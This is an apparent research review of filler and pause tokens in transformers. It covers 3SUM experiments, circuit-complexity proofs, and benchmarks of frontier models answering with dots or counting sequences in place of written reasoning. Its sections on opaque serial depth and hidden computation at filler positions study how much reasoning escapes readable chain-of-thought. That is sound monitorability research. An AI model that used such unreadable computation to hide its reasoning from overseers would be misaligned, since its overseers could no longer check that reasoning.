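Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use extra tokens before the answer. Their main task, 3SUM, is a true/false question that asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short string of digits. The task adds the digits in each place separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is True, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first place and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second, and both sums end in 0.

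Dots make an efficient parallel solution possible. At each dot, the model adds one pair of items in one layer and searches for a third item that cancels the sum in the next. At the last position, it then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot. A list of 12 items has 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so 66 dots are enough.

Pfau and colleagues trained Llama-style models from scratch, with four layers and 34 million parameters. The models learned the task with or without dots when the input had six items of three digits each. With 12 items, accuracy was 100% with dots and 66% without, which the researchers describe as near-random. The models without dots had trained on the data for 25 passes, compared with five for the others.

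To check that the dots carried useful computation, the researchers froze a model trained on 14 items and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The full row had roughly two dots per pair of items, so a model that adds each pair only once should need about half the dots, which is close to this result. In a model trained on an easier version of the task that doesn't require dots, the same procedure reached 100% with 2% of them. The dots therefore helped on the harder task, and the retrained layer did not solve it alone.

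The models learned this only with very specific training data. Half of their examples had dots. The other half had written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, so each written token showed the model what it could compute at the corresponding dot. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, with 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots.

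In eight of nine runs, models also failed to learn to use the dots when trained on solutions in which each step depends on the result of the last. These solutions check the first digits of a triple and go on to the next digits only if the first ones add up to zero. In the ninth run, the model scored above 95% with dots but still reached 93.0% with a tenth of them, so it hardly needed them. Most reasoning in ordinary text also proceeds in steps that depend on earlier results, which gives some reason to doubt that pre-training teaches models to use fillers.

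A weakness of the 12-item comparison is that the model without dots wasn't trained on any written solutions. In a comparison with eight items, its training included some, though apparently step-by-step ones, and a gap still appeared once each item had six digits.

A second task, 2SUM-Transform, resembles a prompt with the question at the end. The model counts the pairs that add up to zero, but every digit is shifted, and only the last token of the input reveals which of ten sets of shifts applies. The model therefore can't finish the work while it reads the items. The fillers repeated the input, alternating with dots, which resembles the second copy of a repeated prompt, discussed earlier. The best of five runs scored 93.6% with fillers, 78.7% without and 95.1% with written steps. Always giving the most common count would score 63%, and models reached 75% within their first pass through the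 training data. The researchers conclude that without fillers, the model learned little beyond how often each count occurs.

### Looking for the steps under the dots

If a model computes the steps of a written solution at its dots, those steps might be readable there. Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with a model of the same size, trained on a mixture of dots and step-by-step solutions. Under the logit lens, the top-ranked tokens in the first two of its four layers were mostly numbers from the problem and its intermediate results. Dots began to rank first in layer 3 and were the most common top token in layer 4, where the second-ranked token was often a number from the written solution.

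Bharadwaj then changed text generation so that whenever a dot ranked first, the program output the highest-ranked token that wasn't a dot. This produced readable steps without reducing accuracy on the true/false answer. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does the reasoning in its early layers and then overwrites it with dots.

Mixed training formats could also explain this result. Half of the training data had numbers where the other half had dots, so a model unsure which format to continue would rank a number second anyway. The altered procedure also feeds the recovered numbers back in as input. From then on, the model is solving the problem with a written chain of thought, and its correct answers don't show what it computed at the dots. The lists had only seven items, close to the length at which Pfau and colleagues' models needed no dots. The doubt about mixed formats applies less to DeepSeek-V3,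 a large general-purpose model in which *Reading Between the Dots* found intermediate values at filler positions.

### Circuits with a fixed depth

Theorists study what extra positions can do in general by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn $n$ input bits into one true/false output. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in the class AC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as $n$ grows and a size that grows at most polynomially (no faster than some power of $n$). The larger class TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which check whether more than a given number of their inputs are 1. Gates in both classes may have any number of inputs.

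A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding a number of dots polynomial in $n$ doesn't let it solve problems outside this class, because the longer input still needs only a polynomial number of gates and the depth remains fixed.

Dots may still help within TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues write 3SUM as a logical formula:

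$$\exists i\;\exists j\;\exists k:\quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

where $i$, $j$ and $k$ are different positions. The quantifier depth of a formula is the number of nested "there is" or "for all" clauses, here three. An attention layer compares every position with every other, which covers pairs but not triples, so they expect models without fillers to have trouble when the depth exceeds two. With $n^k$ dots, each dot can represent one choice of $k$ positions. A problem of quantifier depth $k$ then becomes solvable, if the position encodings are suitable. For 12 items and $k = 3$, this general recipe needs 1,728 dots. The solution with 66 dots is shorter because attention handles the third item.

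The claim that a transformer without dots cannot solve such problems is an unproven conjecture. Pfau and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a model with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 items. They consider this unrealistic because it ignores whether training would find the solution, and their own larger model failed at 12 items without dots. The experiment therefore shows that dots make a solution easier to learn, but not that the model would be unable to solve the problem without them.

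Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in TC⁰. In their proof, a logical formula defines the problem, and each filler stores whether part of that formula is true for one assignment of positions to its variables. To evaluate a clause of the form "there is an $i$ such that a condition holds", a filler attends to the $n$ fillers that differ from it only in $i$. If the condition holds at $c$ of them, attention returns the average $c/n$, and the clause is true if this exceeds $1/(2n)$. Each further layer evaluates a larger part of the formula.

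Merrill and Sabharwal assume a fixed number of layers, logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention that reads only the highest-scoring positions, weighting ties equally. They also assume that the network can select parts of a hidden state before normalising it. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary softmax attention gives the same class of solvable problems if the weights may depend on input length in a simple, computable way. The class also stays the same when the hidden states are made larger, but it changes with numerical precision and the number of layers.

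As part of their proof, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a causal transformer with $\ell$ layers can imitate one in which every token attends to every other, if an input of $n$ tokens is followed by $\ell n$ fillers. The fillers form $\ell$ blocks of $n$, and in each layer a block attends to the one before it, so the later blocks have access to the complete input. For 20 tokens and 32 layers, this would take 640 fillers. In principle, then, extra tokens can make up for everything that the first tokens of a prompt couldn't attend to.

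### When pause tokens provably add power

A proof that transformers with fillers can compute everything in TC⁰ doesn't show that they need the fillers. London and Kanade proved that they do, under certain conditions, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, where "pause token" is another name for a filler. They assume that the number of layers and attention heads is fixed and that the size of the hidden states grows with the logarithm of $n$. They also assume that the model rounds after every addition and caps numbers at a maximum value. The result depends on the numerical precision and on how freely the weights may change with the length of the input.

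| Precision | Weights | Pause tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Chosen freely for each input length | Polynomially many | All of AC⁰, strictly more than without pauses |
| Constant | Produced by a simple program, fixed number of layers | Quasi-polynomially many | Strictly more than without pauses |
| Logarithmic | Either | Polynomially many | All of TC⁰, but a gain over no pauses is unproven |

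The "simple program's" working memory grows no faster than some power of $\log n$, or no faster than $\log n$ itself at logarithmic precision. A quasi-polynomial number is $2^{(\log n)^c}$ for some constant $c$. With $c = 2$, base-2 logarithms and an input of 1,024 tokens, this is $2^{100}$, so the second result has no direct practical use.

The first result follows from comparing circuit sizes. A circuit with about $n^k$ gates, where $k$ is fixed, can simulate any transformer that has no pause tokens. But AC⁰ contains problems that need more gates than that. With enough pause tokens, a transformer can solve these problems by simulating the larger circuits. Each pause token represents a gate or a wire between gates. One transformer layer copies values to the wires and the next combines them at the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The same argument doesn't prove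 a gain at logarithmic precision, because nobody has shown that TC⁰ contains problems that need more than about $n^k$ gates.

London and Kanade also proved that pause tokens can't replace layers. At constant precision, however many layers a transformer has, some deeper transformer can solve more problems, even if both have polynomially many pause tokens.

They tested the unproven case on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Parity is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. The accuracy of their two-layer causal transformer fell to chance by 100 bits. Without the causal mask, it stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and a causal model with one pause token per bit did better still. Here too, the models needed dense supervision. Without extra training targets, no version did better than chance. The targets at the pause tokens were whether the string contained at least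 one 1, at least two, and so on. The causal model without pauses couldn't use these targets, because only its last position sees the whole string. It was trained instead on the parity of the bits so far, so its lower accuracy may partly reflect harder targets.

All these theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. Only finitely many 20-token prompts exist, and a large enough lookup table could answer them all. The theorems therefore can't settle whether a particular 32-layer model needs its suffix to judge the statement about Chicago.

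### A parallel question and a serial one

The limits matter more for some true/false questions than for others. Compare these two:

- True or false: some three of these 12 numbers add up to zero.
- True or false: after these 200 shuffles of five cups, the cup that started on the left is in the middle.

For the numbers, no check depends on the outcome of another, so a model can spread the pairs across the available dots and combine the results in a few layers. With the cups, the effect of shuffle 57 depends on where shuffle 56 left the cup. Each shuffle is a permutation, and answering the question means composing the whole list. Pfau and colleagues name composing permutations as a problem outside TC⁰, which rests on a widely believed but unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer the question for lists of every length, even if the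 number of dots grows polynomially with the length of the list.

Tracking the cup through 200 shuffles doesn't require 200 steps in a row. A model could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs without knowing where the cup is, leaving 100, then 50, and after eight rounds a single one. If each round took three layers, 32 layers would be enough. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model's number of layers is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer could handle longer lists by running the same block of layers repeatedly, with the number of repetitions proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

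Written reasoning makes the cup question easy in a different way. The model writes down the cup's position after every shuffle, so each new step requires only the previous position and the next shuffle. London and Kanade cite results showing that a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it can write polynomially many steps.

### How much information has to cross

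A model also has to move information between positions, and the circuit results put no realistic limit on how much it can move. A single threshold gate can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros, yet large language models often get this wrong. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to limited bandwidth.

The input is split at some point into a prefix and a suffix. The computation on the prefix is unrestricted, but it has no access to the suffix and can pass on only $a$ bits. The computation on the suffix can also fetch up to $b$ individual tokens from the prefix. Its selection can depend on the whole suffix, but it must evaluate each prefix token separately. It then computes the answer with no limit on computing power. A problem is easy if fixed values of $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of every length and every possible split.

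Checking whether some earlier number cancels the last one is easy, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, because the last number determines which earlier number to look for. Checking whether two earlier numbers together cancel it is hard, because whether one of them is useful depends on the other, and the answer can't be worked out from the prefix before the last number is known. Deciding whether ones outnumber zeros is also hard, because the prefix has to pass on a count that grows with the input. In experiments, GPT-4o and the Claude and Gemini models of the time did well on easy problems and failed on fairly small instances of hard ones. With chain of thought, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ are enough for any problem a computer can solve, though the number of steps may be impractically large.

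Judging the statement about Chicago takes very little bandwidth. If solved examples have shown that a verdict will follow, the model can pass on a single bit, true or false, from the end of the statement. If the question is still unknown at the full stop, the model can retrieve "Chicago" and "Canada" at the suffix instead. Low bandwidth therefore doesn't favour either of the two routes discussed earlier, in which the model makes the comparison by the end of the statement and passes on the result, or makes it at the answer position.

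Taken literally, this framework implies that dots can't help, because they come after the cut, where computation is already unlimited, and they don't raise the limit on what crosses it. The 3SUM results don't fit this. In a real transformer, each dot has its own attention and can retrieve its own pair, so total bandwidth grows with the number of dots. The framework's limit may describe what large models usually achieve, but it can't be a fixed property of the architecture.

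### Opaque serial depth

"The longest chain is 32 layers" is a rough measure, because each layer consists of many steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything a human could read. The paper treats the network as a circuit whose gates each combine two numbers or transform one. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a readable token, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

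By this measure, fillers add a little depth after all. Attention sums over all positions, and adding up $T$ numbers two at a time takes $\log_2 T$ rounds. For Gemma 3 1B, the upper bound is

$$4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

Going from 20 tokens to 120 raises it from about 4,405 to 4,425, less than half a percent, while the number of hidden states grows sixfold.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, specify which tokens count as readable. The model must have learned their meaning from human-understandable data in pre-training, and later changes must not turn them into a code for something else, such as hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are allowed, even if the resulting text is hard to follow. An earlier version on the blog of Redwood Research, the organisation behind the paper, gives a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

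$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{size of the hidden state}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

For 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this gives a depth of 2,240 with 20 tokens and 2,304 with 120. If the extra 100 tokens are written reasoning, the total chain becomes about a hundred times longer, but no unreadable stretch exceeds 2,304, because each written token restarts the count. If the model instead fed its final hidden state back in 100 times without turning it into a token, the whole chain would be unreadable, with a depth of about 230,000. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in text has an unreadable stretch deeper than 17,000.

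A dot that the model writes itself also restarts the count of layers, although a reader learns nothing from it. Later positions can use the work done at the dot only by attending to its hidden states, and that route still ends at the last layer, so the dot doesn't hide a longer computation.

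## Whether filler tokens raise accuracy

Pfau and colleagues' small models learned to use dots only when trained on special data. General-purpose models have had no such training, and in 2023 a row of dots mostly did not make them more accurate. Since 2025, however, researchers have found gains in some models on some tasks.

### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether written reasoning helps because of its content or because the extra tokens allow more computation. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant model's reasoning with a row of "..." tokens. The rows ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and with long rows it fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common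 misconceptions.

Most of these tasks left little room for a gain. Written reasoning added only 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points on six of them and lowered accuracy on a seventh. On the eighth, a set of algebra word problems called AQuA, it raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Dots didn't help there either, and this result is the most informative of the eight because AQuA had the most room for a gain.

A forum post from the same year, *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, reports results for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on four mathematics tasks, and for the older GPT-3 models on thirteen Big-Bench Hard tasks. Only GPT-4 showed a possible benefit, and only on GSM8K word problems, where accuracy rose by about 10 points. Many Big-Bench Hard tasks require a series of dependent steps, so there was little theoretical reason to expect extra parallel computation to help.

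### Gains without special training

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that filler tokens raised the accuracy of small open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and the science questions of ARC. They inserted 16 to 8,192 copies of a single token, such as a space, full stop or dash, before "Answer:" and compared the model's scores for the option letters. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained up to 12.4 points. Larger models generally gained less, and beyond 1,024 tokens accuracy almost always dropped to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing.

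The 12.4-point gain is the best result among many combinations of token and length. The prompts also contained no solved examples, so the filler may have helped a weak model with the answer format. Llama-3.1-8B did best with the token that normally marks the end of a text, which could signal that an answer should follow. Jang and colleagues also found in attention maps that filler positions sometimes attended to the question or the options, but they did not block this attention to test whether the gain depended on it.

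Greenblatt's December 2025 tests, discussed earlier for their repeated problems, gave clearer evidence from a much stronger model. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems immediately, a count from 1 to 300 after the problem raised its accuracy from about 45% to about 51%. The count was the same for every problem, so it gave no information about the solution. *Reading Between the Dots* cites another of Greenblatt's results, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

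Newer models can also do more without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks. For each model, they estimated how long humans take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. This time has doubled about once a year since 2019 (the 95% interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days) and is about three minutes for GPT-5.5. They didn't test filler tokens, but the trend is a reason not to assume the results from 2023 hold for current models.

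### Thirteen models and seventeen fillers

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) has the broadest comparison, with three tasks of 1,000 problems each. In the first, the model multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, it evaluates nested arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's. In the third, it counts how many different variables a short piece of code assigns a value to.

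In the ten-shot version, the prompt contains ten solved examples with filler between each question and its answer. After the new question, the researchers write the filler and the word "Answer:" into the model's reply, so the model has to continue with the answer. The baseline is the same prompt without filler. The 17 fillers include the numbers from 1 upwards, the Fibonacci sequence, animal names, the word "pause" and random tokens.

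The table shows the accuracy of ten models with and without the numbers 1 to 100, which take up about 200 tokens.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
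| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

On arithmetic, the three closed models gained 9 to 11 points with filler, and the seven open ones gained almost nothing. The low baselines of most open models can't fully explain this difference, because DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, solved more of these problems without filler than Sonnet 4.5, a closed one. On multiplication, several open models gained as well.

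The smallest differences may be due to chance. The paper describes its error margins as 95% confidence intervals, but most of them match one standard error for 1,000 problems, which is about half as large. For accuracies near 50%, a difference of less than about four points is therefore weak evidence. A paired analysis of the same problems with and without filler could be more precise.

The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, because their developers don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply. Without a prewritten beginning, models often reasoned in words despite the instruction not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, which tends to leave the easy problems. Opus 4.6 appears to gain 30 points on arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses with filler. The reported error margins imply that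 roughly 80 answers with filler were compared with 410 without. Discarding such responses raised Opus 4.5's measured accuracy to 67.4%, compared with 57% to 58% when the model could not reason in words. The abstract gives the largest gain as 13 points, but the largest in the table is 11.2.

Baherwani and colleagues varied the prompt for Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler:

| Prompt | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
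|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| The same, without mentioning filler in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| Filler written by the model itself | 82.0% | 53.5% |

The gain doesn't depend on an instruction to use the filler, but it does depend on placing the filler after the question. This would be expected if the model works on the problem at the filler positions, because the causal mask prevents tokens before the question from attending to it. However, moving the filler after the question also puts the question further from the answer, so the comparison can't separate work at the filler positions from the effects of greater distance.

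### The same filler can help or hurt

The effect of filler on Qwen3-235B's multiplication accuracy depended heavily on the filler's content, which should matter little if filler only provides room for computation. Which fillers helped also depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi were among the worst fillers with no examples, yet they raised accuracy with ten. More generally, the fillers that did the most harm without examples did best with five or ten. The table summarises the effects of all 17 fillers at a length of 100 tokens.

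| Solved examples | Average change (points) | Spread across fillers (standard deviation) | Fillers that helped | Fillers that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 8 |

At another length in the same series, 13 of the 17 fillers hurt without examples and all 17 helped with ten.

The large differences between fillers without examples suggest that some fillers make it unclear whether an answer should come next. After a question and a string of random numbers, continuing the string is a reasonable prediction. Ten examples in which an answer follows such a string remove that ambiguity. With examples, the differences between fillers are small enough that sampling error may explain much of their ranking, though chance alone would shuffle the zero-shot order rather than reverse it.

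Filler can also disrupt the format of a model's answers. In a ten-shot test on the researchers' own servers, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler. It solved none with animal names as filler, and did about as badly with the names of colours or fruits, because it produced long texts instead of short answers. This doesn't show that the model lost the ability to multiply. Similarly, a gain may come partly from filler that makes the expected format clearer. The software that ran the model also affected accuracy. Through a commercial service, the model solved 99.3% of the same problems without filler, and this 8.7-point difference is larger than most of the gains from filler.

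Filler's effect also depends on the task. In Qwen3-235B, every filler helped with counting variables but none helped with arithmetic. In Opus 4.5, nearly all fillers helped with both arithmetic and multiplication, but random tokens helped only with arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues didn't compare the models on counting variables because most already score close to 100% on it.

### Filler that cannot read the question

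Baherwani and colleagues used attention knockout on Qwen3-235B during multiplication to test whether the model processes the question at the filler positions. They blocked the filler tokens from attending to some or all of the text before them, but let the answer attend to everything before it.

| Prompt and filler | What the filler cannot read | No filler | Normal filler | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
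| Zero-shot, counting | Anything before it | 57.3% | 60.9% | 60.7% |
| Zero-shot, counting, separate test | Anything before it | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Zero-shot, counting, separate test | The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Zero-shot, counting, separate test | Other filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| Ten-shot, random numbers | Anything before it | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Ten-shot, random numbers | The question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
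| Ten-shot, random numbers | The solved examples | 64.0% | 67.6% | 66.1% |

In the first row, 3.4 points of the 3.6-point gain remained, although the filler had no access to the numbers being multiplied. Blocking the filler from all earlier text is the strictest version of the test, because filler blocked only from the question might still pick up information about it from the tokens in between. The gain remained under this version too, in both zero-shot tests and in the ten-shot test.

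An equation for a single attention head at the answer position shows how such a filler could still have an effect. Let $a_{\text{prompt}}$ be what the head would read without filler, $a_{\text{filler}}$ the weighted average of the values at the filler positions, and $\beta$ the share of attention that goes to the filler. If we leave aside the shift in positions, the head's output is

$$a = (1-\beta)\,a_{\text{prompt}} + \beta\,a_{\text{filler}}$$

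With ordinary filler, $a_{\text{filler}}$ could contain a partial product. When the filler can't read any earlier text, its keys and values are the same for every multiplication, so it can't store a partial product. It still helped in these tests, perhaps through other effects. $\beta$ still reduces each head's input from the prompt, by an amount that differs between heads. The filler also adds a nearly constant vector to the answer position, which might make a number more likely as the next token. It also moves the question further from the answer, and attention weights usually depend on distance. Baherwani and colleagues likewise suggest that the gain may come from a redistribution of attention or from the change in positions.

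The zero-shot baseline is 57.3% in one test and about 42% in the others, and the score with normal filler varies by up to 3.6 points between rows that should measure the same thing. This unexplained variation makes it hard to interpret the 2.7-point drop when filler tokens can't attend to each other. The paper treats the drop as tentative evidence that the tokens build on one another.

These results also come from one model and one task, with gains of only a few points. Nobody outside Anthropic can block attention in Opus 4.5, so its gain of 10 points on multiplication may have another cause. *Reading Between the Dots* found direct evidence that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 do computation on the question at filler positions. The next section covers that evidence.

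### Patching and probes

The researchers ran their other internal experiments on the task of counting variables, where animal names helped Qwen3-235B much more than Fibonacci numbers did. They gave the model Fibonacci filler and, one layer at a time, replaced the states at all filler positions with those from a run with animal names. A recovery of 1 means that accuracy rose to the level reached with animal names.

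| Patched layer (of 94) | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit originates in early layers. But high recovery at layer 0 is expected, because the states there contain little beyond the words themselves, and replacing all of them is almost the same as changing the filler from numbers to animals. The decline at later layers is more informative, since a patch at layer 40 still recovered most of the difference, while one at layer 70 recovered none. So the answer position apparently receives the benefit mainly in the middle layers and gains nothing more from the filler by layer 70.

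Patching a single filler position had no meaningful effect, so the benefit is spread over many positions. The order of the filler also matters. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as animal names throughout, but the reverse order was worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. This may be because later filler tokens can attend to earlier ones.

None of this shows what the states contain. They could hold a partial count of the variables, or only something general about animal names that helps with the task. Copying the states from a run on a different piece of code would help distinguish these possibilities. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit couldn't come from a partial count.

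Probes provide some evidence that the filler positions hold information about the particular problem. The researchers averaged the states over all filler positions and trained a probe to predict the correct count, where chance accuracy is 20%. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, while a probe on prompts without filler reached 56.0%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 problems, which would make their standard errors about four points. The advantage of animal names is larger than this standard error in most layers.

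On this task, the filler tokens therefore carry information about the code, or at least about something correlated with the answer. Longer code probably assigns more variables, so a probe that detected only code length might also beat chance. Length alone wouldn't explain why animal names give better predictions than Fibonacci numbers on the same problems. But as Baherwani and colleagues point out, the probe shows what can be decoded, not what the model uses. They didn't run the attention knockout on this task, so the gain there might also survive without access to the question.

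They also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. When they rewarded correct answers, the model soon began using certain fillers more often, which for multiplication were colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. But at test time, filler gave no advantage over prompts without it. Fine-tuning on examples also failed.

### A test for true/false questions

There appears to be no published test of whether filler makes a general-purpose model more accurate on ordinary true/false or yes/no questions. The answers to Baherwani and colleagues' questions are all numbers, though the paper calls them "verifiable true/false answers", meaning that they can be checked. Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM task is a true/false question, but the models that gained from dots had been trained for that task. Big-Bench Hard contains some tasks with two possible answers, so the GPT-3 tests may have included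 a few.

*SH2* (2024) provides the closest evidence on factual truth. When the researchers added six dots to TruthfulQA questions for LLaMA-7B, the share of questions on which the best answer scored highest rose from 23.6% to 27.5%, but the score for freely written answers fell from 27.8% to 22.5%. The dots were part of a larger method for choosing the model's output, and six was the best of four lengths, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of filler. Lanham and colleagues had earlier tested dots alone and found a slight drop on the same benchmark.

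A proper test would need enough questions to detect a modest gain. Suppose a model answers a fraction $p_1 = 0.70$ of true/false questions correctly without filler, and filler raises this to $p_2 = 0.76$, about as large a gain as Greenblatt found for Opus 4.5. With a different set of questions for each condition, the number per condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.3924}{0.0036} \approx 856$$

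The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With these values, the test requires about 850 questions per condition. Detecting a rise of three points, from 70% to 73%, would require about 3,550.

Asking the same questions with and without filler is usually more efficient, because only questions with different results in the two conditions affect the comparison. If filler changed 11% of the answers from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, about 350 questions would be enough to detect the improvement. Researchers would also have to choose the filler in advance. If they tried 17 useless fillers in independent tests, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would pass the 5% significance threshold.

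*BoolQ* (2019), a collection of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, has about 3,200 questions in its development set, each with a passage that contains the answer. Its drawback here is that 62% of the answers in its training set are "yes". On a test set with the same share, a model that is right on 70% of both kinds of question has an accuracy of 70%. If filler only made it say "yes" more often, so that it got 85% of the "yes" questions and 55% of the "no" questions right, its accuracy would rise to 73.6%, even though it would be no better at telling the two apart. A test set with equal numbers of each avoids this problem. The statement about Chicago would be a poor choice for a different reason, since a capable model already judges such statements correctly and filler could not raise its accuracy.

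The test would also need the knockout that Baherwani and colleagues used. If the gain remained when no information from the statement reached the filler tokens, it would have to come from changes in position or attention. If the gain disappeared, that would suggest that the model was evaluating the statement at the filler positions.

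## What filler positions contain

In Qwen3-235B, filler raised accuracy even when the filler tokens had no access to the question, so that gain did not come from computation about the question at those positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) did find such computation in two other open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (about a trillion). The hidden states at their filler tokens contained retrieved facts and intermediate results, and replacing those states changed some of the models' answers.

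One example question is "What is the atomic number of neptunium plus the atomic number of boron?" The model has to retrieve 93 and 5 from its weights, add them and answer 98 without writing anything before the answer. The prompt contains five solved examples, then the question, the filler (ten dots, for instance) and the cue "Answer:".

### Large gains on one task, small gains on another

This question is from a task called two-fact addition. In one-fact addition, the model adds a retrieved number to one given in the prompt. In the letter task, the model must give, for example, the last letter of the capital of an Indian state. In the equation task, the model needs no stored facts. The prompt defines variables with nonsense names, and the model must find a value that depends on a chain of them.

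| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

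Filler raises DeepSeek V3's accuracy on two-fact addition by only three points, but it changes a larger share of the answers. With counting filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, and roughly 85 went from right to wrong, judging by the reported significance level.

Filler before the question brought no gain on these tasks, as one would expect if the model works on the question at the filler positions. On one-fact addition, scrambled counting or alphabet sequences did about 10 points worse than ordered ones, so the gain depends on more than the number of extra positions. It also depends on the model and the task. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve on addition, and Baherwani and colleagues found no gain for the later DeepSeek V3.2 on nested arithmetic.

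A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 trained to reason in words, was told to write only filler and then answer, and it did so in 71% of 1,300 attempts. Among these, its accuracy on equations was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

### Attention through the dots

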